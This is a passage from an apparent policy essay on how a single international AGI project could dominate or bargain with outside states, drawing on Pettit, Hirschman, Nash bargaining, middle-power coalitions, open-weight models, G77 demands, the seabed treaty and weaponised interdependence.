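5. The project therefore dominates outside states, however generous it is.

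The first premise is a forecast. It would be false at the start, when every ministry and hospital still had people who could do the work themselves, and might become true ten years later, once those people had retired. It would also be false for a state that could meet its needs with open models.

The second premise is plainly true of API access, though less so of weights a state already holds. Gupta points out that a supplier could slow its responses or substitute an older model without admitting it. She compares this to India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France kept the source code, so although India has the aircraft, it needs French permission to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons.

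The third premise varies most between proposals. A purely American project would not be bound by a treaty. Forethought's plan includes written promises, but only to states that the members vote to keep in good standing, and the United States could block any such vote. A treaty could instead let an independent court make that decision. The court would then need a way to make the project obey, which would be hard if the project had the most powerful technology in the world.

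Gupta illustrates the importance of legal standing with a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict military uses of its model. Anthropic sued, and one court granted a preliminary injunction, although another declined to suspend the designation. A foreign military that relied on the same model could not have brought a comparable case.

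### A consortium that never withholds anything

Suppose that for thirty years the project sells access at cost, pays every outside state a dividend and never refuses anyone. This mostly removes the economic complaint, though some countries may still have lost their best engineers. Then the lead state invades a neighbour, and the UN General Assembly votes on whether to condemn it. In one outside country, the project's AI runs the hospitals, the tax office and the electricity grid. Nobody has threatened the country's foreign minister, but she asks her officials how the project might react and tells her ambassador to abstain.

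Her country has shaped its policy around what it thinks the project wants. It is subordinate in that sense, although the project has done nothing and may not even know. This is the best case for taking domination seriously, because anyone who looked for harm in the supply record would find only thirty years of perfect service.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer criticise Pettit's theory, arguing that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the project is certain to keep up the supply, the minister has misjudged her position and could safely vote as she pleased. If it is not certain, an ordinary theory of freedom already counts that risk as reducing her freedom. Pettit would answer that it matters whether the supply is safe because the project's leaders are kind or because they are unable to cut it off.

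They would disagree about a supplier that was certain to stay generous, because Pettit would still object to it. No real consortium could offer that certainty. If the United States were the lead state, it would hold seven or eight presidential elections during those thirty years, and the minister could not know who would win the next one. She would therefore have good reason, whichever theory of freedom she held, to want limits on the project that did not depend on its leaders' goodwill.

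Generosity from the project could even weaken an outside country's position. A country that used the project's AI for a twentieth of its economy could probably get through a stoppage. If access were so cheap that the country came to use the AI for half its economy, it probably could not. Dividends would do little to help, since the project could stop those too. The country would become less exposed only by receiving things it could keep after a quarrel, such as the model weights, computers to run them and people with the skills to do so.

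### Whether ordinary trade is any different

Most trade does not meet all of Lovett's conditions, which are that leaving is hard, power is lopsided and no rule applies, so depending on trade does not usually make a state subordinate. Japan imports nearly all its oil, but few people would call it unfree. It can buy from many countries, and losing one of them would be expensive rather than ruinous. In other cases the dependence runs both ways. The Netherlands relies on American software, and American chip designers rely on Dutch machines to make their chips, so each side has a reason to be careful. Dependence on a single AGI project probably would meet all the conditions, unless outsiders had something that the project needed just as badly.

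The argument also applies to today's market. A country that buys AI from an American company is exposed to both the company and the government that regulates it. A project under a treaty might improve on this, because outsiders would have promises from governments instead of terms of service that a company can rewrite. But it would also leave them without an alternative supplier. Critics of the monopoly are right that this is a serious loss. It could be worth accepting if the promises were enforceable, but nobody has yet explained convincingly how they would be.

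States also have concerns other than domination. A government whose people rarely see a doctor might reasonably accept a good AI medical service from a supplier it could not control. If the government is a dictatorship, its citizens may not mind much that a foreign power can restrain it. Pettit's theory identifies what a country would give up by accepting, but not whether the medical service is worth it. Critics who think the country should refuse would have to point to a better offer, and supporters of the monopoly doubt that there will be one.

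## The case that outsiders keep bargaining power

Much recent writing on *middle powers* argues that outside states could do without the project's AI, or looks for ways to make that possible, whereas critics who fear domination assume they could not. Middle powers are states with real economic or technical weight but no frontier AI industry of their own. Some make parts that AI chips need. Others have large markets, or could run models that anyone can download. A state with such assets could turn down a poor offer, or hold out long enough for the project to improve it.

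### Who can more easily do without the trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had gained influence over south-eastern Europe through trade. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria made up less than 2 percent of Germany's trade. Stopping this trade would have ruined many Bulgarian farmers but had little effect on Germany. Germany also often paid more than the world price for crops, which made it harder to replace as a customer. Hirschman concluded that the side that can more easily do without the trade has more power over the other.

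The terms a state gets therefore depend on what the project needs from it, as well as on how badly it needs the project. The Netherlands might need the project badly and still get good terms because of its chipmaking machines. A state that only bought API access would be in Bulgaria's position.

### A bargaining example

A state's *outside option* is what it would have if it reached no agreement with the project. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that a few reasonable conditions lead to a single division of the gains from a deal. Suppose that an agreement is worth 100 in total, that the project would get nothing without it, and that the state would have *d*. Nash's solution is the share *x* that makes this product as large as possible:

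(*x* − *d*) × (100 − *x*)

The first bracket is the state's gain from agreeing and the second is the project's. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so the state receives its outside option plus half of what remains:

*x* = *d* + (100 − *d*)/2 = 50 + *d*/2

| The state's position | Outside option | State's share | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternatives | 60 | 80 | 20 |
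| Poor alternatives | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Poor alternatives, plus a benefit worth 20 that the project can withdraw | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Poor alternatives, plus a benefit worth 20 that the state can keep | 30 | 65 | 35 |

The state with poor alternatives gains 45 by agreeing, while the one with good alternatives gains 20. The first state therefore has more to lose if the talks fail, which illustrates Hirschman's point.

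Cheap API access belongs in the third row, and computers on the state's own territory are closer to the fourth. In the fourth row, the benefit is worth 20 but raises the state's share by only 10, because it replaces part of what the agreement would have provided. The project's share falls from 45 to 35, so the project has a reason to lend the benefit rather than give it away. If the benefit instead added 20 to the total, the state would get 75 and the project would keep its 45.

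These results rest on assumptions that would often be false. A project with many customers would lose little by doing without one. If it could earn 40 by using the same computers elsewhere, the state with an outside option of 10 would get only 35. The formula also splits the gain equally, which is reasonable only if both sides can wait equally long. A state whose hospitals had just lost their AI might have to settle for a quarter of the gain, and would then get 32.5 even if the project could earn nothing elsewhere. The model also leaves out the possibility that the project worsens the state's alternatives before talks begin, for instance by blocking its chip purchases.

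Economists also disagree about whether outside options work this way. On another view, a threat to walk away has no effect unless walking away would be better than the deal on offer. Two equally patient bargainers would then split the 100 evenly unless one of them had an option worth more than 50. The state with 60 would get 60, and states with 10 and 30 would both get 50, so a benefit that the weaker state could keep would not have improved its deal. In laboratory experiments that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton published in 1989, people's agreements were closer to this rule than to Nash's formula. The formula fits better when a state can use its alternative during the dispute, because waiting then hurts it less. Model weights running on its own computers would help in that way, but a plan to change suppliers in two years would not.

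### Chips, customers and engineers

States in the chip supply chain are in the best position to keep bargaining power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American AI companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in part of that chain as one of four approaches. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht similarly advises governments to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build their economic and foreign policy around it.

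A single AGI project could weaken this kind of leverage. In Forethought's plan, most of the chip-supplying states would be founding members, so the states left outside would lose the allies they most needed. Rivalry between the great powers is another source of leverage. Forethought's newsletter advises middle powers to use the United States' need for their help in beating China, and to ask for continued access to AI in return. If China joined the project or fell too far behind to catch up, the United States would no longer need that help.

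More countries can bargain with access to their markets than with a place in the chip industry. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and others admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies test models before release and accept independent audits. This could work well when companies compete, because one that agreed would take customers from those that refused. If a monopoly refused, it would lose revenue, but the states would lose access to the AI, which would probably hurt them more.

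Engineers are a less reliable source of bargaining power for outside states, since they can leave. According to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, nearly 70 percent of the world's top AI researchers are already in the United States and China. An AGI project would not need their governments' consent to hire the rest.

### Carnegie's four worlds

The value of these assets depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sort the possibilities by two variables in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). One is the speed of progress at the frontier, and the other is the *frontier premium*, or the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and the open or cheap alternatives.

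Fast progress and a large premium produce what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict them, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Winter-Levy's team thinks the best bet for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

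The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Given the two variables, a state's priorities should differ among them. If the premium is small, a state can get nearly the same AI elsewhere, so it would gain more by helping its firms and hospitals use AI well than by seeking leverage over the supplier. It would have to do this quickly if progress were fast. If the premium is large and progress is slow, it would have time to develop something to trade. The Carnegie researchers consider a supply-chain position valuable in almost every case. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and insure against the most dangerous outcomes.

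Under a single AGI project, a legal ban on frontier training elsewhere would eventually make the premium large. The project would choose its own speed. If it slowed down for safety, outsiders would have longer to prepare than in Chokepoint World, but the ban would stop them from using that time to build a frontier model.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea adopt "modular sovereignty". They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centers, but each would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other settings where buyers care who controls the system. The coalition would still buy from American suppliers, but its stated aim is to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

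Governments would support the coalition mainly as customers. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, while the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would get up to €10 billion of public money. Members would commit a fixed share of some purchases to one another's suppliers and receive access according to what they contributed. The model is Airbus, where one company was responsible for delivery and airlines placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither, and after years of work on standards it had produced no competitor to the American firms.

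The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a related plan, *Capability club*, before India's AI summit in February 2026. The EU would lead a group that might include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In 2024 the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, and all other countries released 13. Members would work together on cheaper ways to develop advanced AI, and would open their data centers to each other in return for a financial contribution. They would also help countries in the global south adopt AI. This help matters most for states with nothing to trade, since another supplier would improve their outside option even if they never used it.

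A coalition would also make it harder for the project to play states off against each other. In the bargaining example, the weaker state got 35 because the project could earn 40 elsewhere. If the alternative customers belonged to the same bloc as the state and refused to deal separately, the project could no longer earn that 40, and the state's share would return to 55.

Holding such a bloc together would be difficult. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or use security ties to discourage states from taking part. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars, while the likeliest European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle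 powers project* (2026) starts from the view that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

### Trading factories for access

Leicht would rather US allies bargain from inside the American supply chain, at least for now. In an interview that Tom Reed summarised, he favours a division of labour in which the United States builds frontier models and its allies contribute what they do well. He estimates that it would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models instead.

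Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* applies this idea to industry. American labs would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply production data and industry expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. Once a factory and a lab had adapted to each other, neither could easily replace the other, so both would have a reason to keep the bargain. This account of the essay comes from a hostile critic, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*.

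Caffarra thinks the labs would end up in control and take most of the profit, however carefully the two sides wrote their contract. Europe already depends on American cloud companies, and she describes the plan as "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own computing and software instead. She also rejects the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant.

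Hirschman's test supports her account of what would happen after the deal. If a German machine-tool maker has rebuilt its production line around one lab's model and the lab withdraws, the line stops, while the lab loses one customer and keeps whatever it has learned. The manufacturer had the most bargaining power before it signed. It could partly protect itself by keeping its data, since there are ways to train a shared model without moving raw data out of the plant.

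Competition between labs would protect the machine-tool maker better. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI labs may keep little of the profit from AI, because their customers can switch at once while the labs' own suppliers are monopolists. If that is right, the machine-tool maker has less to fear from today's labs than Caffarra suggests, as long as it can still switch. With a single project, there would be no other lab to switch to, and her objection would be much harder to answer. Her remedy would also be harder to carry out, because Europe could not legally train its own frontier model.

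### Open-weight models as a fallback

For most states, the main outside option is an open-weight model. The Hindustan Times article suggests that a bloc of middle powers could threaten to switch to such models if the United States restricted access to its own. The threat would be convincing only if open models were nearly as good as closed ones.

Open-weight models are currently fairly close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days these models take to match frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

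Open models lag further behind in some uses that matter to governments. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag in skills relevant to hacking and computer defence. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the overall gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. It adds that poor service from the companies hosting open models may have made them look worse in private tests.

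A state also needs computers to run the models it has downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a Mozilla study. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points lower than the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points lower. Without frontier chips, many non-members in Forethought's plan might hold weights they could not run well.

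If a consortium banned frontier training elsewhere, the supply of new open models would depend mostly on China. Almost all of the largest and best open models are Chinese, according to a review by the analyst firm RedMonk described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If China refused the ban, its companies could keep publishing weights, so the consortium would not have a real monopoly and other states would have an alternative that depended on decisions in Beijing. If China joined, as Forethought's plan hopes, nobody outside the project would be training open models near the frontier. Outsiders would therefore keep this option mainly to the extent that the monopoly failed.

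Even Chinese companies that ignored the ban might fall further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind American companies, and estimates that the lag would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow the American labs. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs seem to close about half of that gap through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for that fraction is scarce, but a project that did not release its best models would leave others less to copy.

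A ban could not take back weights that people had already downloaded, so a country could go on using a 2026 model for years. It might never need a better one to process tax returns. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that states other than the United States and China can get sufficient AI without building frontier models. But an old model would be poor protection against an attacker with a new one, and firms using it would have to compete with firms that had better models.

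A model three months behind when the ban began would be three years and three months behind after three years. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued, the project's models would by then manage tasks about 90 times as long as at the start of the ban. The gap would be smaller if the project slowed down, or if outsiders learned to get more from training runs below the legal limit. Forethought's limit would leave some room for this, but MAGIC's much lower one would leave very little. The gap could also be larger. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

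In the bargaining example, a state that relied on open models might see its outside option fall from 60 to 10 within a few years of the ban, and its share of the next agreement fall from 80 to 55. A state asked to sign such a ban would have more bargaining power before signing than afterwards, so it would do best to insist on compensation in advance, in a form it could keep.

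## What developing countries ask for

A country with no chip industry, few AI engineers and a small market has little to bargain with. Governments in that position mostly argue instead that the world owes them access to AI and help in building their own, and that both should come through institutions in which every state has a seat. The largest group making this argument is the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries at the United Nations that usually issues its statements jointly with China.

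### Access as a right

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates pressed for this provision because they thought economic development required access to science. The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount this history in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) and argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from a technology as important as advanced AI may become. They give five reasons: human rights, the good that sharing would do, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide who benefits, the contributions of people everywhere to the knowledge behind any invention, and injustice in the world economy. They rely on all five together because each has gaps. The human rights argument, for example, is strong where people lack food or medical care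 but weakens once they have them, and AI may not yet be necessary for securing most rights.

If access is a human right, a nurse in a country that has lost its good standing under Forethought's plan still has a claim to it, but that claim would be hard to enforce. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right to science binding on the states that ratified it. The United States, the most likely lead state, signed the treaty but never ratified it.

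The right also belongs to individuals, whereas the G77 speaks for governments and stresses their sovereignty. A government could accept computers on its people's behalf and use them to spy on those people. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compared what delegations said at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 and found that the G77's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay delivered the group's statement, but in its own speech it called for AI grounded in human rights law.

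### Use, capacity and a say

The G77 makes three demands that a single AGI project could meet to very different degrees. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, made in New York in May 2026, asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to models, data and computing power, which would let the group's members use AI. It also asked for technology transfer and research support, so that developing countries would not "remain mere consumers". Its third demand was for a strong voice in setting standards and making decisions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise treat a right to benefit from a technology as separate from a right to help govern it.

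Capacity has become the most prominent of the three. In a second *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in Geneva in July, the bloc predicted that the next divide would be over the ability to develop AI and adapt it to local needs. The South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries set up, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries might come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

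A monopoly could meet developing countries' demand to use AI by selling cheap API access. It could also help them build capacity by training engineers and paying for data centers, but only up to the point where its ban on frontier training applied. Forethought's plan would stop well short of that point because it reserves frontier chips for members. In May, the G77 objected to restrictions on the flow of technology. It was referring to today's market, but the objection would also apply to Forethought's chip rule and MAGIC's export controls.

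Giving outside countries a vote would endanger safety less than giving them the model weights, because a country can vote without holding anything a thief could copy. The obstacle is political, since a real say for 150 countries would take away the American majority in Forethought's plan.

### What governments have agreed so far

Since 2024, governments have endorsed many of these demands in non-binding texts. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It encouraged richer states to help poorer ones. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. They agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, and asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to fund capacity-building through voluntary contributions.

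The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. The panel's 40 independent experts assess evidence and have no power over developers. In their first report, in July 2026, they found that computing power, data, models and expertise remained highly concentrated. The G77 now cites this finding to support its own case.

The annual meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts at most two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts 163 national delegations, although other accounts put the number at about 170. The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion, which is not a negotiated agreement. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in an abstract on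 the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in resources and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Developing countries can take some encouragement from the first area, because the chairs added that countries must build capacity as well as gain access, although no one is required to pay for it.

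The consultations before Geneva help explain why progress on money is slow. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that they drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and researchers, put safety first. Some governments also struggle with the cost of attending, and in April the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could send delegates.

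UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI and in February 2026 set a target of $3 billion. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said the UN would not set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures, as Donmez reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026). Guterres was still calling for the fund in mid-September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The full $3 billion would be about 50 cents for each of the 6 billion people in the earlier equity example, and less than a tenth of the €35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wants for a European AI project.

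Declarations outside the UN have been much the same. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, respect for national sovereignty and more cooperation on open-source technology. After India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that referred to a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. Companies announced large investments around the summit, but much of that money was for data centres in India.

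In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries with AI. His announcement left its voting rules and budget open. Poorer members would need to know both to tell whether they would have a say in the organisation's decisions or only gain another supplier of AI. Another supplier could still be valuable, since an offer from Shanghai would give them a better alternative when negotiating with an American-led project.

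### The September call for an international institution

In September 2026, about twenty governments asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not say that the institution should belong to the UN, although some press reports described it as a call for a UN-backed watchdog. Stubb told POLITICO that he personally would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

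The original signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the call is not binding and creates no agency. It remains open for signature. PYMNTS reported at the end of October that more than 30 leaders had backed a call for an international AI agency, probably the same text.

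The leaders say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The second point would give poorer countries some capacity, but only to test other people's models. Their call includes no commitment on chips, models or money. Only five of the 20 countries, Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, belong to the G77.

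### Where developing countries disagree

The "Group of 77 and China" combines countries that have no frontier AI with one that has the world's second-largest AI industry. China gives up little by supporting its partners' demand for technology transfer as long as the restrictions they complain about are American. If Chinese companies overtook the American ones, China's partners would demand the same of it. Two civil society coalitions already include China in their criticism. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes their complaint that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and have strengthened "neocolonial structures of development".

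Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, argued in Geneva that open-source AI lets developing countries adapt the technology to local needs, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The argument is sensible, but it also serves the interests of China, whose companies publish most of the leading open models.

India has more to bargain with than most of the bloc, and some Indians would prefer smaller alliances. The investor Anirudh Suri, who wrote the Hindustan Times article on digital swing states, suggests a partnership between India, France and Japan that would require AI companies to share model weights and train local engineers in return for access to the partners' markets. India might benefit from such a deal, but Chad could not use access to its market as leverage in the same way, so a universal rule matters more to it.

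The African Union's 2024 strategy treats electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centers' water use as risks of AI. Okolo and Raji connect these risks to the damage that foreign mining and oil companies have done on the continent. The strategy is non-binding guidance, and by July 2025 about 13 African countries had national strategies or draft policies. Some governments are asking for data centers, but others may not want them if they are worried about their water supply.

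### The seabed treaty

A treaty on seabed mining once gave developing countries almost everything they now ask for. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Companies believed they could soon collect the potato-sized lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese there, and only a few rich countries had the technology to try.

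The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to control deep-seabed mining on behalf of all states. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one to keep for the Enterprise or a developing country and let the company mine the other, so the company had a reason to offer two equally good sites.

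The Enterprise would need equipment to mine its sites, so the Convention also required technology transfer. If the Enterprise could not buy what it needed on the open market, companies with mining contracts would have to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. The Convention thus gave poorer countries use of the resource, the capacity to exploit it and a say in its management.

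The General Assembly's rich members had accepted the idea of a common heritage, but many rejected these terms. The Convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer, the limits on production and the possibility of other states amending the mining rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany refused to sign. France and Japan signed but did not ratify. A 1980 law already let the United States license its own companies to mine, so it had an alternative to joining the Convention.

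By late 1993 sixty states, almost all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Its mining system would have had no miners and little money, so they agreed to change it. The 1994 agreement cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology. The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the market or get it through joint ventures, and the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. States no longer had to finance a first mine. The agreement also let groups of states on the Authority's council block decisions, and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined.

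Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national waters. The Enterprise has never mined anything.

Developing countries kept the Authority, the reserved sites and the principle of common heritage, but they lost the provisions most burdensome to technology holders before anyone had to comply with them. The comparison is discouraging for supporters of universal institutions. No country owned the deep seabed, whereas American and Chinese companies own the most capable AI models and the chips that run them, so it would be harder to persuade their governments that AI is a common heritage.

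Metal prices fell in the 1980s, so industrial states lost little by waiting twelve years for better terms on seabed mining. The members of an AGI project might be in more of a hurry, particularly if they needed other countries to sign a ban on frontier training quickly, and this could help outsiders negotiate. But outsiders might be in a hurry too, which could weaken their position. Nobody urgently needed manganese from the Pacific, whereas a government that expected AI to double its economy might not hold out for technology transfer for even two years.

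### Slow institutions and other people's property

Critics of the universal approach think the UN cannot give developing countries what they want. The UN took 22 months to get from the Compact to a two-day meeting. Baerbock was asked how the UN could give the global South real power over the rules for AI, and she replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). She also thinks groups of countries can act before everyone agrees, as they have on climate change.

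Even if countries agreed quickly, the UN would still have no chips or models and little money. After the Dialogue, the UN launched a commission to widen access to AI, with members from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Civil society groups complained that they had no place on it. Including the companies is understandable, because they own the technology. But the commission is modelled on a UN broadband commission founded in 2010, which has relied on the same kind of voluntary cooperation, and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

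The United States openly opposes global governance of AI. In September Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It also reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. This greater attention does not give their countries any more control over American data centers.

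These objections are strong against a UN that tried to build AGI or distribute chips, but weaker against one that helped with work that takes decades anyway, such as training engineers or paying for university computers. A universal body could also judge which outside states were in good standing without owning any chips. However, the seabed treaty suggests that the project's members would accept the body's decisions only if they wanted something from the outsiders in return.

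### Six disputed questions

The four positions disagree about what would happen once a project existed, and the disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. Would members use access to coerce other states? Supporters of a shared monopoly expect members to restrain one another. Critics who fear domination think that outsiders would adjust their policies even without a threat, while those who stress bargaining power expect threats in both directions.
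2. Who would rank the states outside, and by what standard? Developing countries want non-discriminatory access, but states with chips or large markets might prefer a ranking that favoured them.
3. Would the project keep its promises when supplies ran short or relations broke down? Supporters need the answer to be yes in most cases. Their critics want guarantees that work even when the members would rather not comply.
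4. What exactly would the project share? A state might receive answers through an API, computers and trained people, the model weights, or a part in decisions.
5. Is a junior seat worth having? A state with few votes might still learn things early and help to form blocking coalitions, or it might only lend its name to decisions that the lead state had already made.
6. Could a state decline to join? Supporters describe membership and good standing as voluntary, but refusal would mean little if every important supplier and customer had already joined.

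## Would access be used to coerce? The record of technology cutoffs

One government coerces another when it threatens or inflicts a loss to change the other's policy. Governments also withhold technology for other reasons, such as to keep it from criminals or to weaken a rival's army. An outside state loses access either way, but an AGI project that only cut off dangerous users would leave most states free to vote, trade and make alliances as they liked.

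### How a network becomes a weapon

The political scientists Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that ordinary commerce can give a government the power to coerce without anybody planning it. People who join a network tend to connect where many others already are, because a service is more useful when more people use it. A few points in the network, called hubs, therefore come to handle most of the traffic. A user who then leaves gains little unless many others leave at the same time.

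Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s banks sent these by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. A large New York bank, later called Citibank, developed its own messaging system. Other American and European banks feared becoming dependent on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative based near Brussels. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT was a monopoly and had to open its network more widely, which led still more banks to rely on it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

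A state that controls a hub gains two kinds of power. It can learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To monitor a network through its hub or cut others off from it, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, provided they agreed.

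Earlier theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several competing hubs to develop, and thought coercion would hurt both sides when they depended on each other. The history of SWIFT fits Farrell and Newman's account better. But Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure from their account, and open-weight models are closer to that exception than API access is.

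### Whether an AI consortium would meet the conditions

The law would make a single AGI project a hub, even without network effects. Governments and companies would also build software and working habits around the project's models, which would make it harder to stop using the models.

The project could monitor its users as well as cut them off. A finance ministry that used the API to plan a devaluation would be sending the plan to the project's computers. AI companies already have reasons to keep such records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days to investigate misuse. A member state that obtained similar records could learn another government's negotiating position without interrupting the service.

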